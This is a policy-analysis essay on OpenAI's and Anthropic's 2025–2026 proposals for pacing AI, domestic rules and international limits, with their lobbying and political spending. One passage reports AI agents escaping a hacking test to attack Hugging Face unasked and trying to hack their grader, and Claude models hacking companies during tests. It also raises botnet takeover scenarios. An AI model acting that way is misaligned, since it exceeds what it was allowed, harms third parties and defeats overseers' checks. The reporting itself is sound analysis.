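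A forecaster who read only the companies' texts in mid-2025 would have lowered her estimate of the chance of a treaty that included both the United States and China. She would have expected export controls, an American-led group of friendly countries and voluntary testing, with Anthropic pressing for somewhat more regulation at home. She would have had little reason to expect either company to ask for international limits again soon. In October 2025 OpenAI (2025) was still praising the administration's Action Plan for recognising what the country needed to keep its lead.

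She would have been right about the treaty so far, and she would have had a fair idea of what governments would sign instead. The declaration on AI supply chains that the United States and nine partners signed in November 2026 looks a lot like part of OpenAI's compact among allies, and both exclude China. But she would have learned little from the texts that she couldn't learn from governments. Washington had restricted chip exports to China since 2022, and by February 2025 the summits were clearly moving away from safety. Once she had taken the governments' conduct into account, the texts should probably have lowered her estimate of the chance of a treaty only slightly (a likelihood ratio a little below 1).

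Anyone who expected the companies to keep their 2024 and 2025 positions would have been wrong. In June 2026 Amodei complained in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that political institutions were moving far too slowly for AI. The next month, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, Altman proposed an American-led international forum that could act as "a governance mechanism over the labs", and he again cited the IAEA as a model. He kept the offer from his 2024 article to give those who follow the rules access to the technology, but he again included oversight of companies like his own. He had called the IAEA one model among several less than two years earlier, and the Council of Europe's negotiators took longer than that to write a convention without inspections.

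## The companies' calls for limits in 2026

On 19 February 2026 Altman said in New Delhi that the world may need "something like the IAEA" for AI. Five days later Anthropic loosened its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards it must introduce as its models become more capable. The policy had included a pledge to pause development if those safeguards weren't adequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company had dropped the pledge and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

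The two moves can share a motive, since a company that expects to lose ground by pausing alone has reason both to drop a promise that binds only itself and to want a rule that binds everyone. But Anthropic wasn't yet asking for an international rule. In a May paper on two scenarios for 2028, it still argued that democracies must lead in AI and defended American export controls.

### From disclosure to testing

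Anthropic's domestic requests changed first. It had mostly asked lawmakers to make developers disclose their safety procedures and tests, but in June Amodei wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it was time for "more serious and binding regulation". His model was the Federal Aviation Administration, the American agency that certifies aircraft. Trump had already signed an executive order on AI, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported that Amodei wanted to go further by making testing mandatory.

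Under his proposal, a qualified third party would test every model above a threshold of computing power for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a model that failed. The testers could work for a public agency or for government-authorised private organisations.

Amodei also said he hadn't asked for this earlier because nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the risks would take, and he thought detailed rules might have missed the important risks. Anthropic had learned this from its own scaling policy. He wrote that a company that fixes its safety requirements in advance may well spend 95 per cent of its compliance effort on items that turn out to matter very little. This is a fair argument against writing detailed rules too early, and it applies even more to a treaty,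 which is harder to amend than a national law.

The June essay's international proposal was close to the "entente" he had proposed in 2024, but members would also make their safety rules compatible, and newcomers would have to meet the coalition's standards. Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs". The Toda Peace Institute objected that a biological weapon designed with AI would threaten people whether or not their government belonged to the coalition, and that global risks need governance with global reach.

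In June, Amodei acknowledged that the most powerful systems might one day resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials" and need stricter control, but he did not ask anyone to slow down. "I don't think we should get ahead of ourselves," he said. In July, staff at AI companies added to the pressure to slow down with an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, which both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed. Altman proposed his American-led forum the same month.

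### The summer's incidents and Amodei's plan

By 12 September Amodei had changed his mind about slowing down. "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models," he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), and he gave two reasons.

One was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors, which researchers call recursive self-improvement. Amodei feared that, unchecked, this process could outpace people's ability to understand and control the systems.

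His other reason was an attack in July on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for others to download. OpenAI had been testing the hacking skills of its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves) when the agents broke out of the test and into Hugging Face's systems. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had joined the attack. Amodei stressed that nobody had asked the agents to attack these targets, and that they had also tried to hack the program grading them. The damage was small, but he worried that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

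Anthropic had incidents too. According to Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development*, it disclosed in July that Claude models had hacked into the systems of three companies during security tests, and disclosed another case the week before the essay. Amodei argued that every developer should act as if the Hugging Face attack had happened to it.

The dates partly support his account. The attack came after the essay in which he asked for tests and before the one in which he asked for a slower pace, so it may well have caused that change. It can't explain his demand for binding tests in June or Altman's return to the IAEA in February, because both came before it. Of his two reasons, the claim about acceleration is more useful to a forecaster, because it rests partly on models that outsiders haven't seen.

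He set out his plan in three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier company would give outside assessors continuing, employee-like access, so that they could check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this at once and asked governments to require it of the others.
2. **Democratic coordination.** Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to "the rate of unchecked AI progress". Amodei noted that some of this would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements among rivals.
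3. **Global coordination.** The United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, "to the extent this is possible", while taking the difficulty of verification seriously.

Amodei's plan is less specific about its international steps. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* lists desks, access badges and company laptops for the evaluators. For the global step, he offered a range of possible agreements, described in Kumari's *AI slow down* (2026). The easiest would ban certain dangerous uses, such as help with biological weapons. Governments might then agree to test models for acute risks, set up a global standards body, and perhaps limit the speed of recursive self-improvement. He thought an agreement to slow AI development as a whole would be much harder, because each side would have an enormous incentive to cheat.

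Amodei said any of these agreements would need either strong verification or a scope narrow enough that cheating wouldn't give the cheater an existential military advantage. A ban on helping people make biological weapons could meet this condition with weak inspections, since a state that broke the ban would gain little militarily over a rival with its own advanced AI. A limit on recursive self-improvement would need strong verification, because even a few months of secret progress might be decisive.

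### How much time a lead can buy

According to Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, Amodei also argued that democracies acting alone could slow down only by the size of their lead over projects associated with the Chinese Communist Party. He therefore wanted to keep that lead "as large as possible", as quoted in TechRadar's *Anthropic CEO calls for pacing AI frontier model development*. He again proposed to do this through export controls and better security against theft.

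Amodei's timetable is hard to reconcile with this limit. He hoped that slowing down would give "an extra year or two" for safety work, but Kumari cites Fortune's judgement that American companies are only months ahead in performance. Amodei expected export controls to widen the lead over the next three to five years, but he expected a swarm capable of seizing the internet in as little as six months. If these estimates are roughly right, the democracies can't gain the time he wants by slowing down on their own, and they would need some agreement with China well before export controls had widened the lead.

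Amodei answered that a wider lead would give both sides more room to negotiate limits later. That is plausible if China comes to see that it can't catch up. Bauschard, who writes about education and AI, pointed out that China might instead decide it had to act soon. He cited a warning from FP Analytics that if Chinese leaders believed American companies were close to human-level AI, they might move against Taiwan or disrupt the American effort before the advantage became lasting. He also noted that Amodei feared AI might escape human control, yet assumed that a Chinese lead would give China weapons it could control.

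### What the rivals agreed to

Altman replied the same day, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier," and promised that OpenAI would also accept embedded evaluators. Three days earlier, OpenAI had called for mandatory national safety rules, according to Reuters' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules* (2026), so it had already given up the "purely voluntary" partnership it had wanted in 2025.

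Elon Musk, who runs xAI, also agreed with Amodei but then qualified his support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he thought research was unlikely to slow, though companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about Amodei's main worry, recursive self-improvement, because a company can still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

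Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary and pointed to Meta's decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). The industry's apparent agreement in September therefore covered different positions. Altman and Amodei agreed on evaluators and on the need to pace development, Musk accepted limits on release, and Zuckerberg preferred to leave the decision to each company.

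The promise about evaluators was the easiest to check, and early results were mixed. Anthropic had begun working with evaluators by the end of November. The blogger thezvi called the commitment excellent but wrote that the companies weren't giving the full employee-like access they had promised, partly because they wanted to protect their intellectual property. If a company hesitates to show its methods to an evaluator it has chosen, it will probably resist showing them to inspectors from an international body with Chinese members.

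### The Security Council and the White House

Altman and Amodei addressed the United Nations Security Council on 23 September. ABC News reported that Altman asked for international standards, "accurate and speedy" reporting of incidents, and secure channels for governments and companies to share them. He said the most important decisions could not be left to "labs in San Francisco alone". Amodei said badly managed AI could be a risk to humanity as a whole. Both said their companies would slow down if they recognised a threat, although both companies had released new models since first calling for pacing.

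The day before, Trump had told the General Assembly that the United States "rejects" a global attempt to regulate AI and that he would not stifle its growth. He also said the country was leading China "by a lot" and would keep its lead. Kumari quotes an earlier summary of his view: "whoever wins AI wins".

In 2025 OpenAI wrote what the administration wanted to read, but at the Security Council Altman and Amodei asked for something the president had just refused. Their appeal is therefore better evidence of what they believe, because a company takes a risk by contradicting a government that controls its export licences and buys its products. But it is weaker evidence that a treaty is coming, since the president was the person they most needed to persuade.

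A week later they accepted much less. On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a committee of each company's board, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. Amodei later said it advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators across the industry. That is a fair reason for him to sign, but the accord also let Trump show he had acted on AI safety without a law or a treaty.

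### The proposals of 30 November

Anthropic's lobbyists had meanwhile been trying to turn its ideas into law, and a draft bill leaked in September. In a statement that thezvi quotes in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Anthony Cimino, the company's head of federal affairs, said the bill left out some of what Anthropic wanted. He said the ideas in Amodei's essay on pacing were so new that the company was still working out whether they could become policy. So when Amodei asked the industry to slow down, Anthropic had no legal text that would require a slowdown.

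Anthropic's CEO outlined five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), all for American legislation. Companies would assess the risks of an advanced model before training it or using it internally. Independent testers would examine the model, and the authorities could block it. Evaluators would work inside the companies. A company would have to wait before using a powerful new model to develop its successor, and would have to meet safety thresholds before advancing further. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) called the proposal more detailed than those of OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI.

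Amodei wanted this law to be a minimum that American states could exceed, and he didn't want compliance with it to shield companies from liability for harm. He wrote that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution". But he considered stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might then build it first and because he thought it could be built safely.

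Altman and Brockman published their proposal a few hours later. They wanted limits on how far AI may surpass people, and those limits could rise as safety methods improved and people became more capable. At each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient. At the first, the main question would be whether people could still monitor the model's actions. Altman admitted in a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) that this was "not a natural position for me", since he loves technological acceleration.

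The proposal built on an essay of 22 November by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, according to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). Its most original part is the measure. OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gave the N words that actually came next in a text the probabilities p₁, p₂, …, p_N, then:

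perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower scores, so a ceiling on capability would be a floor on perplexity. (In practice models predict pieces of words, but the calculation is the same.)

The score depends on the test text and on how a developer's software divides it into pieces, so companies can't simply compare their published numbers. Pachocki conceded that companies' scores are hard to compare and that perplexity misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*. Under an agreement that relied on perplexity alone, a developer could therefore stay above the floor and still make its model more capable by letting it reason for longer. OpenAI proposes to use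 other evaluations too, but doesn't specify them. Diario TI adds that outsiders can't verify OpenAI's figures, which come from its internal code.

Even so, OpenAI now has a metric for its limits, which its 2023 proposal lacked. Amodei welcomed the metric as a step towards a common measure of capability. But OpenAI still hasn't said where the first limit should lie, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that ignored it. In 2023 it had at least proposed an international authority to carry out inspections.

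### The calls compared

The table compares the 2026 texts and appeals that went into some detail.

| | Binding? | National or international | China | Who verifies | What is limited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, June | Yes | US law, compatible rules among allies | Outside the coalition unless it meets the standards | Public agency or authorised private testers | Release of models that fail tests for four risks |
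| Amodei, September: companies and democracies | Voluntary at first, with government support later | Democratic countries | Excluded | Embedded evaluators | Rate of "unchecked" progress |
| Amodei, September: global step | Agreement between governments, form left open | International | Included | Unsettled | From dangerous uses up to the speed of self-improvement |
| Altman at the UN, September | Not specified | International | Not specified | Not specified | No limit specified, but standards and incident reports |
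| White House Accord, September | No | United States | Excluded | Outside auditors | No capability limit, but internal controls |
| Amodei, November | Yes | US law | Separate talks, with export controls kept | Public or licensed testers, embedded evaluators | Training, release and use of models to build successors |
| OpenAI, November | Not specified | Standards shared by developers | Not mentioned | Nobody named | How far AI surpasses people |

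The only binding rules either company described in detail are American. Amodei specified which risks to test for, who would test for them and, by November, how many days a company might have to wait. He named no international body to do comparable work, and OpenAI's November proposal gives no government a specific role.

Amodei also made the international step more conditional over the autumn. In his one-sentence summary of it in September, he mentioned the difficulty of verification, and he argued for export controls elsewhere in the essay. In his November summary, he wrote that the United States should pursue coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls". In a footnote he applauded the White House for agreeing to an incident hotline with China.

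A company that pairs talks with controls may still want a treaty. Wiblin argues in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that stronger controls would improve the American negotiating position if Washington ever wanted an AI treaty with China. States have often negotiated arms agreements while continuing to compete. But the controls would help only if the United States were willing to relax some of them in exchange for limits it could verify. Amodei proposes maintaining them during the talks and doesn't say what China would get for signing.

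A centre for AI governance at Fudan University in Shanghai analysed Amodei's June essay as a guide to the "real demands" of a leading American developer. It examined the commercial and political considerations behind Anthropic's positions and asked how far later American regulation had exposed a gap between companies' safety claims and their concrete interests. The centre doesn't speak for the Chinese government, and some suspicion was to be expected because the essay's proposals would have denied China chips. Still, the analysis suggests that an American company's appeal may do little to persuade Beijing while it campaigns for export controls.

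### Other explanations for the timing

Amodei gave accelerating research and the summer's incidents as his reasons for calling for limits. The companies' calls also coincided with Anthropic's stock-market listing, public hostility and the November elections.

Anthropic listed its shares on Nasdaq in November, and OpenAI was preparing to go public too. A company about to sell shares benefits from looking responsible, particularly after its models have broken into other companies' systems. But it also has to persuade investors that it will grow, and Prothom Alo noted that every new capability can help justify a public offering. A call to slow down is unlikely to persuade them unless they expect the slowdown to bind competitors too. If Amodei had called for pacing only to help the listing, he would have had less reason to publish a stricter and more detailed proposal within two weeks of it.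 The listing therefore seems unlikely to be the main reason for his call, though plans to sell shares may have affected how both companies presented their views.

Public opinion fits the dates better. Wiblin cites polls in which four in five Americans wanted the government to keep AI safety rules even if doing so slowed development. About 67 per cent thought AI was advancing too quickly and 2 per cent too slowly. In June Amodei listed "a remarkable public backlash" among the reasons policymakers had become unusually open to action, though he rejected the idea that the industry merely needed better marketing.

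Companies also had to worry about stricter proposals, such as the bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar to ban superintelligent AI permanently. Such a bill gives a developer a reason to support moderate rules even if it would have preferred none, because they offer legislators an alternative to the ban. This motive explains OpenAI's call for mandatory rules somewhat better than Amodei's, since Anthropic had wanted binding rules of some kind since 2023.

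The elections probably help to explain why Amodei wrote an outline for legislation in November, though they can't have caused the September calls, which came before them. By Wiblin's count, Democrats will have at least 250 of the 435 seats in the House of Representatives and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. He thinks AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth most important issue behind the result. He considers it possible to get the 60 votes that a bill usually needs to pass the Senate. If Trump vetoed the bill, Congress would need 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate to override him, so 40 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate would have to join every Democrat.

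A treaty would be harder still. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve it, again 67 votes if every senator takes part, but senators can't negotiate a treaty or ratify it over the president's objection. Other binding international agreements also need the president to conclude them. The new Congress could therefore give the companies an American law over Trump's opposition, but not a treaty. Unless he changes his mind, a forecaster who takes the November proposals seriously should raise her odds on an American law well before her odds on a treaty that binds the United States by the time his term ends in January 2029.

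## What the companies lobbied for

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were both publicly asking for binding American rules. Their lobbying is a better guide than these statements to which rules they would accept, but the evidence is patchy and nearly all of it concerns national or European law.

### What the records reveal

Companies that lobby the US federal government must report every quarter how much they spent, which subjects and bills they discussed and which offices they contacted. The reports don't include which side a company took, so a topic in a filing isn't enough to tell support from opposition, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out. In the second quarter of 2025, Anthropic lobbied on the AI provisions of a budget bill, according to Axios' *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying spending as more industries shell out* (2025).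 Those provisions included a ten-year ban on state AI laws. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had opposed the ban in the New York Times that June, but a company that wanted it would have listed the same topic.

The spending figures are more precise, and the table gives the latest ones. Those for Nvidia, Anthropic and OpenAI come from Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026), those for Meta from Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026), and those for Alphabet (Google's parent) and Microsoft from Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*.

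| Company | Federal lobbying, US$ million | Quarter of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | 5.9 | July to September |
| Alphabet | 5.3 | April to June |
| Microsoft | about 3 | April to June |
| Nvidia | 2.15 | July to September |
| Anthropic | 2.11 | July to September |
| OpenAI | 1.53 | July to September |

Anthropic's lobbying spending has grown quickly. It spent $910,000 in the second quarter of 2025, and it spent more in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). OpenAI did not reach $1 million a quarter until this year.

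POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* put the combined third-quarter spending of OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia at about $7.5 million, but the amounts in the table add up to $5.79 million. Infobae attributes the difference to Nvidia's use of a tax-code definition of lobbying, which the other two don't use. That makes Nvidia hard to compare with the others, but it doesn't obviously explain why two totals from the same filings would differ.

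More lobbying spending also doesn't mean more opposition. A company may spend more because it has more bills to fight or more to support, and POGO cites a count of at least 99 AI bills in the current Congress.

The European Union keeps a Transparency Register, in which organisations that lobby its institutions estimate their annual spending and list the laws they are tracking. The register has much the same weakness as the American filings. Letters on particular bills are more useful because the company has to take a side. Papers that officials release under freedom-of-information rules are also more useful, although they often come out long after the lobbying.

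Trade associations make it harder to tell what any one company wants. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), whose members include Google and Meta, asked Connecticut's governor this year to veto a broad AI law, but he refused. Google may not have agreed with everything in the association's letter, but its dues help pay for such campaigns.

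### OpenAI and the EU AI Act

The best-documented case is OpenAI's lobbying in Brussels. In *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*, Perrigo (2023) used documents that Time obtained from the European Commission, including a seven-page white paper that OpenAI sent to officials in September 2022.

The draft AI Act imposed its strictest duties, such as traceability and human oversight, on "high-risk" systems. OpenAI wanted to keep its general-purpose models out of that category. "By itself, GPT-3 is not a high-risk system," it wrote, though it accepted that customers could use the model in high-risk ways. It asked the EU to drop an amendment that would have covered systems whose text or images people could mistake for human work, and argued that requiring labels on AI output would be enough. It also sought exemptions for some uses in employment and education, such as drafting job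 descriptions or exam questions.

The text the European Parliament approved in June 2023 left out the amendment and gave the makers of powerful general models a shorter list of duties. "They got what they asked for," said Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, a campaign group. But Microsoft and Google had lobbied for similar changes, so it isn't possible to say how much OpenAI achieved by itself.

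OpenAI sent the white paper eight months before it called for an international authority, so the paper alone doesn't prove that the company asked for opposite things at the same time. OpenAI also told Time that policymakers had requested its comments and that the draft had since changed substantially. But in May 2023, the same month as that call, Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI might "cease operating" in Europe if it couldn't comply with the Act. He soon withdrew the threat.

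### California's SB 1047

SB 1047, which California's legislature passed in August 2024, was a more direct test. It mainly covered models that cost more than $100 million to train, so it was aimed at the companies that had asked for regulation the year before. Developers would have had to follow a written safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down.

OpenAI opposed the bill. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, that the federal government should regulate frontier AI because of its importance to national security. He also wrote that a state law could slow innovation and drive engineers out of California.

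Anthropic instead bargained for changes to the bill. In July it publicly asked legislators to rely more on holding developers responsible for disasters and less on prescribing precautions, and to drop a proposed state agency. Legislators accepted several of its requests. In August Amodei gave the amended bill hedged support, telling Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs but that he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill in September, objecting in part that it regulated only the largest and most expensive models.

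### The fight over state laws

A national law can preempt state laws, barring states from making their own rules on the same matter. In March 2025, OpenAI requested a form of preemption that would protect it from state rules. Congress considered a ten-year ban on state AI rules that summer, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the budget bill.

President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, ordering the Justice Department in December 2025 to set up a task force to challenge their AI laws. Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI Act, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026). The lawsuit made xAI's opposition to the law clear, whereas a quarterly lobbying filing can leave a company's position in doubt. Colorado replaced the law with a milder one in May, before any court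 had ruled.

The industry argues that companies can't easily follow fifty sets of rules. At a debate covered by Keith (2026) in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, said, "The real question is do you have a harmonized national approach or not?" The concern is reasonable, though by CCIA's own count states enacted only 131 (about 12 per cent) of the 1,134 AI bills introduced in 2025.

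The main federal proposal is now the FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in July 2026. It covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would have to plan for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent reviews, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). As introduced, the bill would have stopped states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. In November Trahan published an outline that would let stricter state laws remain in force. Amodei asked for the same thing that month.

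In September, OpenAI backed outside audits, the central requirement of the FRONTIER Act, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*.

Both companies have also supported state laws. Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53 before it became law in September 2025. The law, a lighter successor to SB 1047, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. OpenAI and Anthropic both spoke in favour of New York's RAISE Act when Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025. She had by then negotiated a milder version, which cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. New York completed the final text in 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027.

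A company that supports a state law doesn't necessarily oppose federal preemption. OpenAI and Anthropic praised New York's law and also called for a federal one. Saxena reports that an earlier version of the federal package would have taken over the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. A company may back a state law because it wants the rule or because it wants Congress to copy a mild version of it.

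### The political funds

In 2026 the disagreement over state laws spread to the midterm elections, where two networks of super PACs with opposite aims spent heavily. A super PAC is an American political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives the spending totals.

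| | Leading the Future | Public First |
|---|---|---|
| Link to a frontier AI company | OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, as a donor | Anthropic and its chief executive, Amodei |
| Aim | Light federal regulation | Stricter regulation |
| Spending | At least $54 million | More than $63 million, by its own count |
| Candidates elected | 41 of 48, with two races uncalled | 10 of 17 |

Leading the Future's better success rate is weak evidence of its influence, since many of its candidates were running in safe seats. Campaign filings up to 20 October show lower totals than the table. UA.News' *AI groups spent $15 million on US congressional elections*, citing CNBC, put direct spending on candidates at about $34 million for Leading the Future and $39 million for the groups that favour stronger safeguards.

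The biggest contest for Leading the Future and Public First was a Democratic congressional primary in New York in June. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Alex Bores, the state legislator who wrote the RAISE Act, and Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost with 35 per cent of the vote to the winner's 39. OpenAI's president had helped to finance Leading the Future, although OpenAI had spoken in favour of the RAISE Act six months before the primary.

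Brockman gave the money personally, so it would be wrong to treat it simply as OpenAI's position. OpenAI's staff evidently saw little difference. After the race, many of them protested, and Brockman withdrew a planned second donation of $25 million. He had already given $25 million earlier in the year.

Anthropic's money is also hard to classify. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Amodei gave $1 million to the Public First network, and that Anthropic gave millions to an associated non-profit on condition that it not use the money for elections. Even with that condition, a donation for policy work may leave the network with more of its other money for campaigning.

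Some of the spending is hard to trace. Leading the Future has a non-profit arm that can run issue advertisements without naming its donors, according to *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026). Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), summarising Sledge's analysis, reports that the network also sent more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations, which a watchdog group says breaks disclosure rules. Meta has set aside $65 million to elect AI-friendly state officials, according to a New York Times report cited in *Big AI Spends Big On Lobbying*.

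### Has the industry captured AI policy?

Regulatory capture means shaping a rule or regulator to serve the regulated firms instead of the public. Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about it for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024). The experts were mostly worried that industry influence would lead to no regulation, weak regulation or regulation that favoured some goals too heavily. Fifteen mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing what policymakers discuss and how they see it. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, including lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research.

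A small set of interviews can show how companies might influence policy, but not how often they succeed. Still, the results suggest that lobbying records miss a lot of that influence. Altman's 2023 proposal for an international authority may have drawn attention to future systems and so influenced policy more than anything in OpenAI's filings.

The best recent evidence is on political donations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counted more than $180 million in donations from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and groups that don't disclose their donors. The centre, which campaigns for tighter rules on political money, argues that this spending drowns out ordinary voters. But the total includes money from donors who were trying to defeat each other's candidates, so it measures the industry's effort better than its success.

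The industry doesn't seem to have captured policymaking completely so far. It lost the Senate vote on state laws and the fight in Connecticut, and Sledge found that only 5 per cent of the AI funds' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. The campaign-finance and industry observers he interviewed thought the funds had noticed how unpopular AI had become. But Congress still hasn't passed a law on frontier AI safety. NDTV Profit notes that a determined opponent can stop or dilute a federal bill much more easily than supporters can pass one, so a company that prefers no law can get what it wants without winning a vote.

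### Strict rules for the largest models?

The companies' reply to the charge of hypocrisy is that they want strict rules for the most capable models and oppose broad rules that would also cover harmless ones. Altman drew this distinction in 2023, when he proposed licences only for models above a threshold.

It fits the EU case fairly well. OpenAI could consistently oppose a rule so broad that it treats a model as dangerous because someone might use it to draft a job description. The final AI Act of 2024 put extra duties on general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code for complying with its rules on general-purpose models, while Meta refused. But OpenAI didn't propose strict duties for the largest models when it first met Commission officials in 2022. One official source told Perrigo that the company "did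 not tell us what good regulation should look like".

OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047 is much harder to reconcile with the reply, because that bill targeted the largest models. An objection to states making the rules would not fully explain it, since OpenAI requested a voluntary federal scheme when the White House asked for its views seven months later. In 2024 and 2025, OpenAI opposed a strict state law for frontier models without supporting a strict federal one. Its support for the audits in the FRONTIER Act fits the reply better, since that bill covers only a handful of developers.

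Anthropic's record is more consistent. It gave qualified support to SB 1047, endorsed SB 53 and wants states to remain free to exceed a federal minimum. Self-interest could still explain some of this, because strict rules can burden a company's rivals more than the company itself. Experts interviewed by the Associated Press thought both companies seemed to want to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). The companies could still sincerely want those rules to be strict.

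### Scoring statements and lobbying separately

A simple score makes these comparisons easier to check. Give a company one number for its public statements and another for its lobbying, on the same scale:

- **+2:** it supports a specific binding text as written, or wants it to be stricter.
- **+1:** it supports binding rules in general, or part of a specific text.
- **0:** it takes no side.
- **−1:** it wants a rule to be narrower, weaker or later.
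- **−2:** it wants to defeat a rule or replace it with a voluntary one.

The gap is the score for statements minus the score for lobbying. For OpenAI the results might be:

| | Statements | Lobbying | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | +1: called for licences and an international authority | −1: asked the EU to narrow the high-risk category | 2 |
| 2025 | −1: Altman called European-style prior approval disastrous | −2: sought a voluntary scheme with protection from state laws | 1 |
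| September 2026 | +1: called for mandatory national rules | +1: backed the audits in the FRONTIER Act | 0 |

Averaging OpenAI's statement and lobbying scores for 2022–23 would give 0, the same as for a company with no opinion. That would hide the gap of 2 between them, which arose because OpenAI was asking for rules in general while trying to reduce the duties in the one major law then under negotiation. Statements alone can also mislead. OpenAI gets +1 for its statements in both 2023 and 2026, but its lobbying score is two points higher in 2026, so its support for binding rules deserves more weight now.

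Another scorer could easily differ by a point, so a gap of 1 means little. The lobbying score for 2026 is provisional, because OpenAI endorsed the audits in public and its filings don't show what it asked for in private. The score also leaves out Brockman's donations. Counting them would make the company look less favourable to regulation.

### Little evidence on international texts

None of these scores measures lobbying on a treaty. The Council of Europe's AI convention would be the obvious place to look for it. States must apply the convention to public authorities and to companies that act for them. For all other companies, each state can either apply the convention's obligations or take "other appropriate measures" against the risks. That choice largely determines what the convention can require of a company like OpenAI. The American government pressed for flexibility on the private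 sector, but there seems to be no public record of OpenAI or Anthropic taking a side. The states also negotiated much of the text in a drafting group closed to outside observers.

American filings show that OpenAI contacted the State Department, which would normally lead treaty negotiations, in the third quarter of 2026. Infobae lists the subjects of OpenAI's lobbying that quarter as cybersecurity tests, safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information with competitors. The antitrust request fits the calls for pacing, but none of the subjects is a treaty, and it isn't clear which of them OpenAI raised with the State Department.

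A forecaster should therefore leave OpenAI's lobbying score on an international agreement blank. Entering 0 would treat missing evidence as evidence of neutrality. Copying OpenAI's +1 on the FRONTIER Act would assume that a company willing to accept American auditors would also accept international inspectors.

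## Why a company would want binding international rules

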